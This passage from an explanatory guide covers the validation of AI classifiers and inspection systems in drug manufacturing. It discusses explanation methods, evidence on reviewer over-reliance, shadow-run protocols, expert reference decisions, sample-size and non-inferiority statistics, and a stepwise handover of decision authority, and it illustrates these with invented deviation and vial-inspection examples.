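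A firm can also run fixed rules on the same data. For the hypothetical 3 March stop, a rule could compare the 14-minute duration with the 10-minute limit and search the report for any mention of open vials. If the rule and the model give different results, a person reviews the case. The rule's result does not depend on the model's explanation of its decision, but rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated.

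The most direct check is to change one fact in the input and run the model again. In the invented record, the supervisor did this by adding that vials were open, and the classifier's score rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. That small increase is much better evidence of a fault than the highlighted words "sensor reset." The firm could have found the fault before launch by adding the same fact to a set of test reports.

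Such tests need a control, because any edit can change a model's output. In Rastogi's strongest result, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile the model had rejected than when added to one not mentioned in its output. The firm should also add a harmless sentence of similar length and compare the effects. With a language model, it should repeat each run, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that answers and explanations can vary between runs.

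Changing only one fact can also miss effects that depend on a combination of facts. In the SHAP example, removing the open vials lowers the score by 0.50 if the report mentions the restart but by only 0.20 if it does not. Partly for this reason, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real cases that differed in up to two features. The invented firm could look for similar pairs among its past deviations.

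### Whether explanations help reviewers

Even an accurate explanation may not help a reviewer find errors. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to vial inspection. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each checked 200 product images for defects such as missing components. All saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The paper also reports a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions.

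Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, with AI answers that were wrong 40% of the time. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw a language model's explanation.

| Task and explanation | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | AI errors corrected without | AI errors corrected with |
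|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection, heat map | 88.6% | 96.3% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays, heat map | 79.1% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 48.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Accuracy in the first two rows is balanced accuracy, which weights defective and sound cases equally. The factory workers caught more of the AI's errors with heat maps and took no longer. But on average they did only slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

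The radiologists did better overall with heat maps, but how they handled the AI's errors matters more for safety. They accepted more of its correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, and they found the same share of lesions as before. On the logic questions, people given explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues also found that an explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. They gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

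One interpretation is that explanations help when people can check them directly. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, and a careful reader can follow a logical argument, but a highlighted shadow on an X-ray is still hard to interpret. Two studies of fact-checking fit this interpretation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some displays helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

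Explanations tend to make people more trusting. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people SHAP charts, LIME charts, heat maps and similar displays, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The gain in self-rated understanding was largest among those with the least experience of such displays. A firm that relied on such ratings could conclude that its explanations worked even if reviewers were approving more wrong labels.

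*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, found signs of over-reliance or automation bias (accepting a machine's proposal without enough checking) in three of 11 studies of how well trust matched the AI's competence. These signs were most likely when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. The invented firm should therefore highlight whole sentences that reviewers can compare with the report, and measure whether reviewers catch more wrong labels with the highlighting than without it.

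### Readable models or proven performance

Some people think critical decisions need a model whose workings a person can read. Others think demonstrated performance and good records are enough.

The best argument for readable models is that testing cannot find every serious error. The invented firm would need more than five years of clean cases to show that its classifier meets the strictest review threshold, but an expert could spot the air filter gap in the point system in an afternoon. A readable model also doesn't need a SHAP or LIME description, which could be wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* claims more broadly that human oversight is superficial without adequate explainability, because people cannot meaningfully evaluate outputs they do not understand. This seems too strong, since a reviewer can read the deviation report and judge the deviation without knowing how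 the model graded it.

The argument for judging a model by its performance is that catching defects protects patients, whether or not anyone can explain how the model found them. Human inspectors often can't explain how they notice a hairline crack either, but a firm can still test them on vials with known defects. If a neural network finds more cracks than a set of readable rules, using the rules instead would let more cracked vials through.

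In Pharmaceutical Online's *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?*, Gillian Buckley of PhRMA, the US trade association for research-based drug companies, gave the example of a model that combines scientific equations with machine learning to warn that a bioreactor batch is going wrong. The manufacturer can compare the model's predictions with documented results and gain confidence in it over many batches. But Buckley also said that a model's explainability should inform how much human oversight it gets, and that even small changes in how it is used can affect its credibility.

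Draft Annex 22 takes a position between the two. It requires the feature review in section 8 and performance at least as good as that of the process being replaced, but it does not require a readable model.

Whether a firm should rely on performance or choose a model people can read depends on how easily it can count the model's errors. A firm can test a vial inspection system on thousands of vials with known defects before using it, so it can justify the system mainly by its performance. High-risk deviations are rare and varied, so being able to read the model that classifies them is more valuable. If the hypothetical classifier missed 12 of 120 high-risk deviations and the point system missed 18, the firm would have a reason to prefer the classifier, though chance could explain a difference that small. If both missed 12, the firm should use the readable point system.

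## Planning and running the shadow period

The invented firm has a frozen classifier and a draft review rule, but it doesn't know how the classifier would grade the deviations staff will report next month. A shadow period lets the firm find out while qualified people keep making every decision.

### Where shadow running comes from

Drug regulators once expected something similar for ordinary software. In the computer annex to its manufacturing guide, PIC/S (2007) told firms replacing a manual system to run the old and new systems in parallel for a time as part of testing. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, has published a stricter version, under which a firm's records should show that the two systems ran in parallel and gave equivalent results before the computer system replaced the manual one.

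European regulators dropped the clause in 2011. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU revises law on computerised systems in manufacturing* (2011) called the requirement "obsolete". The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) kept the underlying principle that quality should not fall when a computer replaces manual work. Dropping the clause made sense for conventional programs, which a firm can test against a written specification. A learned model has no specification for each answer, so observing it alongside people is more useful.

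Hospitals have revived the practice for medical AI, usually under the name "silent trial". *Artificial intelligence in context* defines a silent trial as integrating an AI system into its intended operational systems without letting it affect patient care.

Shadow runs are easy to confuse with other tests.

| Test | Cases | Do the outputs affect decisions? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Archived | No | Does the model grade past cases correctly? |
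| Shadow run | Live | No | Does it grade cases correctly as they arrive? |
| Pilot | Live, on a small scale | Usually | Can people use it in their work? |
| Process validation | Production batches | Not a test of AI outputs as such | Does the manufacturing process reliably make acceptable product? |

Archived cases can differ greatly from live ones. An archived deviation report is often the final version, to which a supervisor may have added the decisive fact. A classifier tested on final versions gets information that it won't have when an incident is first reported.

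In a pilot, people use the outputs, so nobody can tell what they would have decided alone. Arif Azad, director of engineering validation at Pfizer, said in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* that a successful pilot proves feasibility, whereas routine use must prove that the organization can control the tool throughout its life cycle. A shadow run doesn't prove that control either, and the firm must still validate the software's access limits, audit trail and other functions.

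### What FDA expects

No FDA regulation or guidance appears to require shadow running by name. The closest text is the agency's 2004 guidance on process analytical technology, meaning instruments that measure material during production. FDA recommends that a firm analyze the risk to product quality before trying an experimental instrument on a production line. The firm can do this within its own quality system without notifying the agency, and should treat the instrument's data as research data.

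FDA intends to inspect such research data only in exceptional situations. But if a firm uses the data to support validation or a regulatory submission, as the invented firm plans to do with its shadow results, FDA will inspect them in the usual way. The guidance covers measuring instruments, though, so it applies to a text classifier only by analogy.

Shadow running also helps a firm meet its binding duties under Part 211. Months of scored outputs from the firm's own site are good evidence that the classifier performs satisfactorily and that staff have checked its outputs, as section 211.68 requires. The quality unit can also review these outputs when it decides under section 211.100 whether to approve a procedure that uses the classifier.

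### Published runs

No drug maker appears to have published a first-hand account of a shadow run that includes its design and results. Automated visual inspection is a natural place to look for one, because the machines already photograph containers. *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), is the closest account there, but it describes an offline experiment.

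A drug company's engineers trained a neural network on saved images from vial inspection. They had checked 2,500 of the images by hand, and another 17,300 kept the label that the existing inspection machine had given them. The engineers then tested the network on 37 new images of good vials that the machine had wrongly ejected. An early version classified 8 as good. After training on more varied images, the network classified 24 (65%) as good.

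These results concern wasted product more than patient safety. None of the images came from units released for human use, so the experiment could not show whether the network would catch defects the machine had missed in those units. The engineers also found that some inspection systems do not keep images permanently. A firm planning a shadow run should first check whether its system does, and should save images of accepted vials as well as rejected ones.

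The best evidence of what shadow running can reveal comes from a children's hospital. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than an unobstructed one. Guessing would give 0.50.

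From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on new patients, which the treating clinicians could not see. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial, of which 136 were obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. Much of the problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92 and the model caught at least 97% of the obstructed kidneys.

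A test on held-back images could not have exposed this fault, because those images had the same format as the training images. The miss rate alone would not have exposed it either, because the model flagged everything in the first trial and therefore missed nothing.

Hospitals offer less guidance on how to run a shadow period. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified as silent evaluations. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the true answer in the clinic. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls this lack of guidance concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

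### The protocol

The firm should settle the details in an approved protocol before the first live case. The table shows what the invented firm might write.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Frozen parts | Classifier 2.3, the software that prepares the text, and review rule 5 |
| Cases | Every deviation at the site, in the version first submitted |
| Connection | A read-only account, with outputs stored in a separate database |
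| Access to outputs | A safety monitor and a database administrator |
| Reference decisions | Two experts grade every report independently, and a third settles disagreements |
| Acceptance criteria | Limits on the miss rate and on false alarms, with separate limits for sterile and packaging areas |
| Faults | Staff record and investigate each one as a deviation from the protocol |
| End | 31 December 2027, after one full year |

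PIC/S's published draft of Annex 22 does not mention shadow running, but several of its clauses suit the practice well. Under clause 7.2, a firm should approve a test plan in advance, containing the metrics, acceptance criteria and test script. A process expert should be responsible for the criteria. Under clause 4.3, the criteria should require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The invented firm does not yet know its staff's miss rate, so it should have experts regrade a set of past reports before it sets the limit for the model.

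The firm must freeze everything between the original report and the label, as the JPEG fault shows. If it changes the software that extracts text from the report form, it is testing a different system.

Someone should test the connection separately by logging in with the classifier's account, trying to change a grade, and confirming that the system blocks the change. Automatic emails and dashboards can also show an output to someone who acts on it. Graders should not see the labels, and neither should their supervisors, who could hint at them.

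The log of outputs should have no gaps. If the connection fails for three days and ten reports go unscored, the firm can run them later through the same frozen classifier and mark them as late, but it shouldn't drop them. Clause 7.3 calls for a documented investigation and a full justification if a firm doesn't use all its test data.

A fault that requires a change to the model is more serious. The firm can use the cases collected so far to fix the model, as Kwong and colleagues did, but it then needs new cases to test the repaired version. The same applies to choosing thresholds, which *Artificial intelligence in context* lists among the uses of a silent trial. If the invented firm adjusts its cutoff using the first three months of cases, it should test the new cutoff only on later ones.

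The planned end date keeps the firm from stopping when the results happen to look good. A classifier that misses 5% of high-risk deviations has about a 21% chance of catching all 30 that arrive in a typical quarter. With this classifier, a firm that stopped after its first quarter without a miss would have about a 62% chance of stopping within a year.

### When the AI flags a hazard that people missed

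Suppose the classifier labels a report "high-risk" in March, but the grader has already signed it off as minor. If the classifier is right, a dangerous batch may be days from release. The firm cannot leave the label in a closed database until December, because the duty to investigate under section 211.192 has no exception for discrepancies that an experimental tool detected first. FDA's 2004 guidance also recommends scientifically evaluating trends that new measuring tools reveal in an existing process.

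To deal with this, the invented firm appoints a safety monitor, a qualified person who does not grade deviations or sit on the expert panel. The software shows the monitor a case only after the grader has signed, and only if the classifier labeled it "high-risk" and the grader did not. The monitor reads the report within one working day, always before the batch is released, and speaks to the operator if necessary. If the hazard could be real, the monitor takes it to the quality unit, which corrects the grade and opens an investigation under the normal procedure. The audit trail must accurately record what prompted the correction.

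The comparison can still be valid because the firm scores the first answers. If the experts later confirm the hazard, the grader's original "not high-risk" counts as a miss and the classifier's label counts as a correct detection. The panel should receive a copy of the file with all grades and the monitor's notes removed.

The extra work is small. If the classifier rates 150 deviations a year as high-risk and 108 of them truly are, the other 42 are false alarms. Even if the graders correctly rate all 42 as not high-risk, the monitor will have about one case a week to check, plus any of the 108 that the graders missed. When the grader rates a case high-risk and the classifier does not, the case already gets a full investigation, so the comparison can wait.

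Graders who notice corrections to their grades may become more careful, which would make the existing process look better than it was. If the corrections show that graders keep overlooking the same kind of hazard, the firm should retrain them at once, even though this changes the process it is trying to measure. It can record the retraining date and report the results from before and after that date separately.

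### Setting the reference decisions

A disagreement between the classifier and a grader does not show which was wrong. To score both, the firm needs a reference decision for each case, from either expert adjudication or a laboratory test. Under clause 5.3 of the draft, the process for checking labels should ensure a very high degree of correctness and may include independent verification by several experts.

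The panel should grade each deviation using all the facts that later emerged, because the firm wants to know the true risk. But the classifier and the grader had only the first version of the report. If an operator left out that he had reached over open vials, both may have graded the report reasonably and still missed a dangerous deviation. The panel should also record whether the first version contained enough information to justify a "high-risk" grade, because misses caused by omissions could be prevented by a better report form but not by a better classifier.

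A firm can save experts' time by sending them only the cases on which the classifier and the grader disagree, but the experts will then miss every error that the two share. Shared errors are likely if the classifier learned from past grades, because it may have learned the graders' mistakes too. For example, the vial inspection network described by ISPE learned from 17,300 images that carried the existing machine's labels, and it picked up that machine's tendency to eject good vials.

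Checking a random sample of the agreed cases helps less than it might seem. Suppose the classifier and the graders both call 1,000 deviations "not high-risk", and two of them are in fact high-risk. If experts check 200 at random, the chance that they find neither is

(800 / 1,000) × (799 / 999) ≈ 0.64.

They would therefore miss both about 64% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check 777 of the 1,000, so the invented firm may as well check every report. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of 1,200 reports, that takes 400 hours a year between them.

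Full checking can still miss mistakes, because deviations with a low grade get a short investigation and the facts that would reveal a mistake may never reach the file. The kidney trial had a related problem, since a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, which was itself the clinicians' decision. For a random sample of the agreed "not high-risk" cases, the invented firm should do more than reread the report. An investigator could interview the operator and check the equipment's logs.

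### Keeping the test cases independent

A test overstates a model's performance if the model has already seen the cases. Under clause 6.1 of the draft, firms should use technical or procedural controls to keep test data out of the model's development. One way is to collect the test data only after training has finished, which a shadow run does automatically.

A firm that instead takes its test cases from an existing archive needs more safeguards. It should set the cases aside before training begins, and the model's developers should never have had access to them. It should keep all copies in a protected store whose audit trail logs access and changes, and record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. A model that fails on the same cases five times and passes on the sixth may fit only those cases.

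Under the draft, people who have seen a model's test data should not help train or validate that model. If a firm is too small to keep these roles separate, anyone who has seen the data should work on the model only when paired with a colleague who has not. The invented firm's expert panel should therefore take no part in retraining the classifier.

Live cases can still resemble the training data too closely. If a sensor on line 2 fails every week, the first report of the shadow period may repeat the last report in the training set almost word for word. For process data, Windmann and colleagues recommend splitting by time or by batch and leaving a gap between the sets, which they call a purge window. The invented firm could exclude the first few weeks of shadow cases from scoring, provided it says so in the protocol.

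Under clause 5.1, the test data should also cover the full range of intended use, including rare variations. A shadow run includes only the cases that arise while it is running. A full-year run would cover seasonal changes and the annual shutdown, but it may not include a single product mix-up. The firm can add archived reports of rare events that it kept out of training. Invented reports are harder to defend because clause 5.6 recommends against generating test data, for example with generative AI, and requires full justification for doing so.

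### How long the run must last

The number of high-risk cases sets the length of the run. Suppose the invented firm wants 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of high-risk deviations. As with the review threshold, the chance of seeing no miss must fall to 5%, but *n* now counts truly high-risk cases rather than cases that the classifier passed:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 299.

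At 120 high-risk deviations a year, that takes about two and a half years. A single miss would raise the requirement to 473 cases, or almost four years.

The table shows what shorter runs could establish if the classifier missed nothing.

| Length of run | High-risk cases | Highest miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 9.5% |
| 6 months | 60 | 4.9% |
| 12 months | 120 | 2.5% |
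| 2.5 years | 299 | 1.0% |

Even a very good classifier could fail the longest test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. To have a realistic chance of passing, a firm needs to plan for more cases, allow a few misses or accept a looser limit.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. The 523 kidneys in the first silent trial came from only 150 patients, some of whom had several scans. If one faulty sensor causes ten high-risk deviations, they provide little more evidence than one would, so the firm should count related deviations both as a single case and separately.

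The invented firm could shorten the wait by including other sites or archived cases. With 200 archived high-risk reports that the classifier had never seen, it would need 99 live ones, which would take about ten months. This works only if the archived reports resemble new ones, including in how much information the first version contains. The firm should report results for the two groups separately, because a failure found only among the live cases would suggest that the archived reports were unrepresentative. Without other sites or archived cases, the planned one-year run can support a limit of about 2.5%, which is a weak basis for leaving "not high-risk" labels unreviewed.

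Vial inspection is much easier to test. A firm can collect or make defective vials in advance and confirm each defect before the test. The hypothetical machine that runs at 300 vials a minute would inspect 299 defective vials in about a minute. The same proof for each of ten defect types would take 2,990 vials and about ten minutes. Passing one cracked vial through the machine 299 times would not provide that proof, because it tests only a single crack.

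*Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* recommends freezing the trained model and running it through the existing qualification tests for inspection machines, which it says need no modification. Clause 6.4 of the draft adds that physical units used to train or validate a model should not appear in its final test unless the features are independent. The firm should also keep the physical test units where relevant.

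A prepared set cannot contain every defect that production will create, and it gives little indication of how many good vials the machine will reject in a normal week. A short shadow run on the line would measure those false rejections and reveal changes in lighting or glass that the prepared set lacked.

### What a shadow run cannot test

Graders in a shadow run never see the AI's labels, so the run cannot show whether they would correct the classifier's mistakes or approve them without checking. The radiologists in the heat-map experiment overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heat maps, an effect that a shadow run would have missed. In the invented firm, operators might also change how they write reports once they learn that certain words trigger a full investigation.

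The problem is greater when the AI changes the process itself. Suppose a model recommends raising a fermenter's temperature by two degrees at hour 3, but in shadow mode the operator leaves it alone. The readings at hour 4 reflect the operator's choice, so the firm never learns what the increase would have done, and the model's next recommendation starts from conditions the operator created. Once the model has control, a small error at hour 3 could affect every later reading and recommendation.

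*AI as an intervention* similarly argues that in medicine, silent trials can show how a model behaves under real conditions, but the ideal evaluation measures what happens to patients when clinicians use the model. The paper emphasizes randomized trials but acknowledges that they are expensive. A drug maker could run a smaller randomized trial by showing graders the model's labels for a random subset of deviations and having experts check every deviation, with or without a visible label.

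A firm could first let a process-control model run a simulated or small-scale vessel. A simulator like the penicillin fermentation that Windmann and colleagues used could respond to the model's settings. It would reproduce only the behavior its builders knew about, so the first production batches under the model's control would still need close supervision.

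## Reading the shadow results and granting authority

By the end of the hypothetical shadow year, the expert panel has graded all 1,200 deviations and found 120 to be high-risk. The classifier missed six of these, fewer than the 12 the firm assumed when it drafted its review rule, and the firm's own graders missed eight. Whether six is few enough depends on the standard the firm has to meet and on how much of the difference could be due to chance.

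### Why the people need a score too

Under clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22 ("No decrease"), a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. PIC/S adds that this implies knowing how well that process performs. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, takes this to mean that firms need a measured baseline for the people doing the job today. Without one, a firm may compare the model with an imaginary reviewer who never makes mistakes, or assume that any model must outperform tired people.

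The baseline should cover the whole existing process. If a supervisor rereads every grade before it takes effect and corrects some of them, the firm should score the corrected grades. Scoring the uncorrected grades would set the baseline too low.

Clause 4.3 is also only a minimum. The hypothetical graders miss one high-risk deviation in 15, and a model that only matched them would perform just as poorly. The firm can set a stricter limit, and probably should, given the consequences of a miss.

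### The Knapp method

Makers of injectable drugs have measured human inspectors this way for decades. *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection* (Knapp, 1999) describes a 1940 court case in which Bristol Labs disputed FDA's claim that the company's ampoules contained visible particles. On the witness stand, the inspector who had reported the particles could not tell the contaminated ampoules from the good ones, and FDA lost the case.

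Knapp and his co-workers concluded that an inspection finds a defect with some probability, which they could measure by repeating the inspection. They published their method in 1980, after using it at the drug maker Schering-Plough to validate a semi-automated system for clearing a backlog of a life-saving antibiotic.

A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma used the method at its Vernouillet plant. Staff prepared a test kit in which 10% of the units contained particles of kinds known from production. Five inspectors each went through the kit 10 times, giving 50 results per unit. A unit's detection probability is the share of those 50 inspections that rejected it. Units that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone", and only these count in the comparison:

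reject zone efficiency = sum of the detection probabilities in the zone / number of units in the zone

The machine then inspects the same units repeatedly. It passes if its average over the zone equals or exceeds the inspectors' average. These five defective units are invented:

| Unit | Inspectors' detection | Machine's detection | In the reject zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | Yes |
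| B | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| C | 80% | 76% | Yes |
| D | 60% | 96% | No |
| E | 20% | 0% | No |
| **Average for A, B and C** | **90.0%** | **91.3%** | |

The machine passes, but it does worse than the inspectors on unit C. If C contains a glass particle, the average has hidden the machine's weakness at detecting glass. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing detection rates separately for each category of defect, using a product-specific kit and at least ten inspections.

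LEO Pharma also wanted to know whether the machine had rejected units for the right reason, because its product can contain harmless bubbles. Staff had about 4,000 image sequences to check from fifty machine runs. The company used published tables to find how many runs it needed for 95% confidence. With 80 units in the reject zone and an efficiency of 88%, it needed only 12 runs, but it would have needed 31 with 30 units.

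Regulators have adopted the principle behind the method. The PDA Letter, a trade magazine for makers of injectables, quotes the revised European annex on sterile products, under which automated inspection should be "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods". FDA's *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) recommends that machines be validated to meet or surpass human capabilities, that the quality unit control the test sets, and that nobody being tested know which units are defective. FDA lists this guidance as a draft, not for implementation.

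The Knapp method needs two changes before a firm can use it for deviation reports. First, several graders should read each report once, instead of one grader reading it ten times, because a grader remembers a report after the first reading. Second, the firm needs expert reference decisions to find hazards that graders habitually overlook. The method counts only the defects that people usually notice, so these hazards would fall outside the reject zone.

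### Comparing the classifier and the graders case by case

The invented firm has those reference decisions for all 120 high-risk deviations.

| | Graders right | Graders wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | 108 | 6 |
| **Classifier wrong** | 4 | 2 |

The classifier's miss rate is 6 / 120, or 5.0%, and the graders' is 8 / 120, or 6.7%.

The firm scores "undecided" cases by the label the classifier would otherwise have chosen. For example, a report with an estimated 0.30 chance of being high-risk is undecided under the firm's review rule, but its more likely label is "not high-risk", so it counts as a miss if the report is in fact high-risk. If undecided cases were left out of the score, the classifier could score better by marking difficult cases undecided. The firm should separately count how many of the six misses its review rule would have sent to a person, which measures how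 well the rule catches the classifier's misses.

The classifier and the graders had the same result on 110 of the 120 cases, so the difference between them comes from the other ten. Let *b* be the four cases that only the classifier missed, *c* the six that only the graders missed, and *n* the 120 high-risk deviations. The paired difference and its approximate 95% interval are

*d* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

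*d* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Here *d* is −2 / 120, or 1.7 percentage points in the classifier's favor. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √9.97 / 120, or about 5.2 points. The interval runs from 6.8 points better than the graders to 3.5 points worse. The formula is rough with only ten disagreements, so a statistician should check the result with a more exact method.

### Ruling out a harmful loss

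A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The invented firm set its margin at 2 points, or at most 2.4 more missed high-risk deviations a year. The classifier passes only if the whole interval lies below that margin. The interval's upper end is 3.5 points, so the classifier fails, even though it missed fewer cases than the graders did.

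The classifier failed because 120 cases are too few to rule out a loss the firm has called unacceptable, so the failure doesn't show that the classifier is worse. An ordinary significance test would find no difference here, since two equally good graders would split ten disagreements at least this unevenly about 75% of the time. But the firm can't treat that as proof of equality, because a test with very few cases will almost always find no difference, however bad the model is.

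Draft Annex 22 does not mention a margin. Read literally, clause 4.3 might allow no loss at all, or it might require only a lower observed miss rate, in which case the classifier has already passed. The second reading is hard to reconcile with clause 5.2, which calls for enough test data to calculate the results with adequate statistical confidence. A small margin, justified in terms of patient risk and approved before the run, seems the most workable interpretation, but European inspectors have not endorsed it.

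The table shows how many high-risk cases the firm would need for an 80% chance of passing if the classifier and graders kept disagreeing on about 8% of them.

| What the firm wants to show | True performance of the classifier | High-risk cases needed | Years at 120 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 points worse | 1.7 points better | 485 | 4 |
| No more than 2 points worse | Equal to the graders | 1,630 | 14 |
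| Not worse at all | 1.7 points better | 2,340 | 20 |

Under the strictest reading, one plant could take two decades to show that a slightly better classifier is not worse. Clause 7.3 also requires the firm to document, investigate and fully justify a failure to meet its acceptance criteria, so noting that the result was close is not enough.

### Results that mislead

If the experts had checked only the disagreements, they would not have seen the two high-risk deviations that both the classifier and the graders missed. The firm would have counted 118 high-risk cases, of which the classifier missed four (3.4%) and the graders missed six (5.1%). The difference would still be 1.7 points, so checking only disagreements is a reasonable way to decide which of the two is better. But it makes both miss rates look lower than they are, so it is unsafe for estimating how many high-risk deviations the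 firm would overlook.

The ranking can even reverse when it is based on overall accuracy. Suppose the classifier raised 36 false alarms during the year and the graders raised 20. The classifier was then right on 1,158 of 1,200 reports, or 96.5%, and the graders on 1,172, or 97.7%. The graders score higher despite missing more high-risk deviations, because 1,080 of the reports describe minor ones. If the firm raised the cutoff for calling a report high-risk, the classifier's false alarms might fall to six and its misses rise from six to 24, yet its accuracy would improve to 97.5%.

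The firm also has to split its results by site, product and type of defect or deviation. Bhandari's client discovered that its tool was undergrading packaging deviations only when it compared several months of grades by site. The invented results contain a similar problem:

| Area | High-risk deviations | Missed by the classifier | Missed by the graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile filling | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 6 (6.7%) |
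| Packaging | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The classifier is much better than the graders in sterile filling and appears to be worse in packaging. The packaging interval runs from about 4 points better to 24 points worse, so the difference could be due to chance. The firm should still find out why those five cases went wrong before letting the classifier decide anything in packaging.

Splitting the data into too many subgroups creates false alarms. If a firm tests ten independent subgroups in which nothing is wrong, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The firm should name the important subgroups in the protocol and treat any other pattern as something to investigate.

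The interval is also reliable only if the firm tests once, at the planned end. Suppose the classifier is really 2 points worse than the graders. A single test would wrongly pass it about 2.5% of the time. If the firm tested every quarter and stopped at the first pass, the chance would be about 6%.

Changing the rules midway does more damage. If the firm lowered the cutoff in June after seeing three misses and then rescored the whole year, those three would count as correct detections only because someone had picked the cutoff to catch them. Choosing a 4-point margin after seeing the results would also turn the failure into a pass.

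### Handing over authority in steps

No regulator prescribes a sequence for giving a model more authority. The steps below arrange the higher degrees of authority in an order that a firm can follow and reverse.

| Step | Evidence required | Who signs | What sends the firm back a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with full review | A completed shadow run, with every miss investigated | Process owner and quality unit | Graders change correct grades to match wrong labels |
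| Approval before action | The model meets its criteria, and reviewers correct its errors | The same, plus the process expert responsible for the criteria | Reviewers approve planted errors, or a subgroup misses its limit |
| Reduced review for named low-risk classes | Enough passed cases in each class without a miss | The same, with the quality unit approving each class by name | A sampled case turns out to be high-risk |
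| Action within fixed limits | Tests at the limits, then supervised production | The same, plus engineering and the staff who handle FDA applications | The system crosses a limit or fails a challenge test |

The quality unit signs at every step because each step changes a written procedure under section 211.100. A vendor's test report can't replace that sign-off. Under clause 2.2 of the draft, the drug maker should have the documentation and review it even if a supplier trained and tested the model.

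Each move also changes the process in which the model is used. So even if the software has not changed, under clause 10.1 the firm should assess whether to retest the model and fully justify any decision not to retest.

Azad told Pharmaceutical Online that human-in-the-loop assistance is the starting point for tools for tasks such as batch-record review. He would begin routine use only after defining the data sources, model version, review process, exception handling, monitoring and retirement plan. The invented firm should have all of these in place before its first step, because labels start to influence graders as soon as they are visible.

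In the first step, a grader reads each report and enters a grade before seeing the classifier's label. If either the grade or the label is "high-risk", the deviation gets a full investigation. In the shadow year, this rule would have missed only the two deviations that both the graders and the classifier missed, while the graders alone missed eight. It would have added at most 36 investigations of minor deviations. These results are a good reason to use the classifier as a second reader, although they were too weak to justify replacing the graders. The main uncertainty is whether graders would read as carefully once they knew the classifier was also checking.

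The procedure for this step must keep graders from lowering a "high-risk" grade merely because the classifier disagrees. Training should cover the classifier's poor results in packaging. Validation should confirm that the software hides the classifier's label until the grader has entered a grade.

In the second step, the reviewer sees the label with the report and approves or changes it. This saves time but gives the label more influence, and the shadow run doesn't show how reviewers respond to it. The firm can test them by attaching wrong labels to copies of closed reports in a training system, so that no false label enters a real record. If the firm plants 29 errors and the reviewers correct them all, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those.

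Reviewers need to pass such a test before they start and retake it periodically, which would also provide the operator monitoring that clause 3.3 describes. The invented firm should not take this step yet, because the classifier has not met its 2-point margin.

The third step allows some labels to take effect without human review. Suppose the invented firm designates late calibration paperwork as a low-risk class, which had 80 reports in the shadow year. The classifier flagged three as high-risk and passed 77, and the experts agreed with every label. At a loss of $2,000 per miss, the firm needed about 60 clean cases, so this class qualifies. If reviewers still check a 10% sample, the firm would avoid about 69 reviews a year, saving $6,900 at $100 each.

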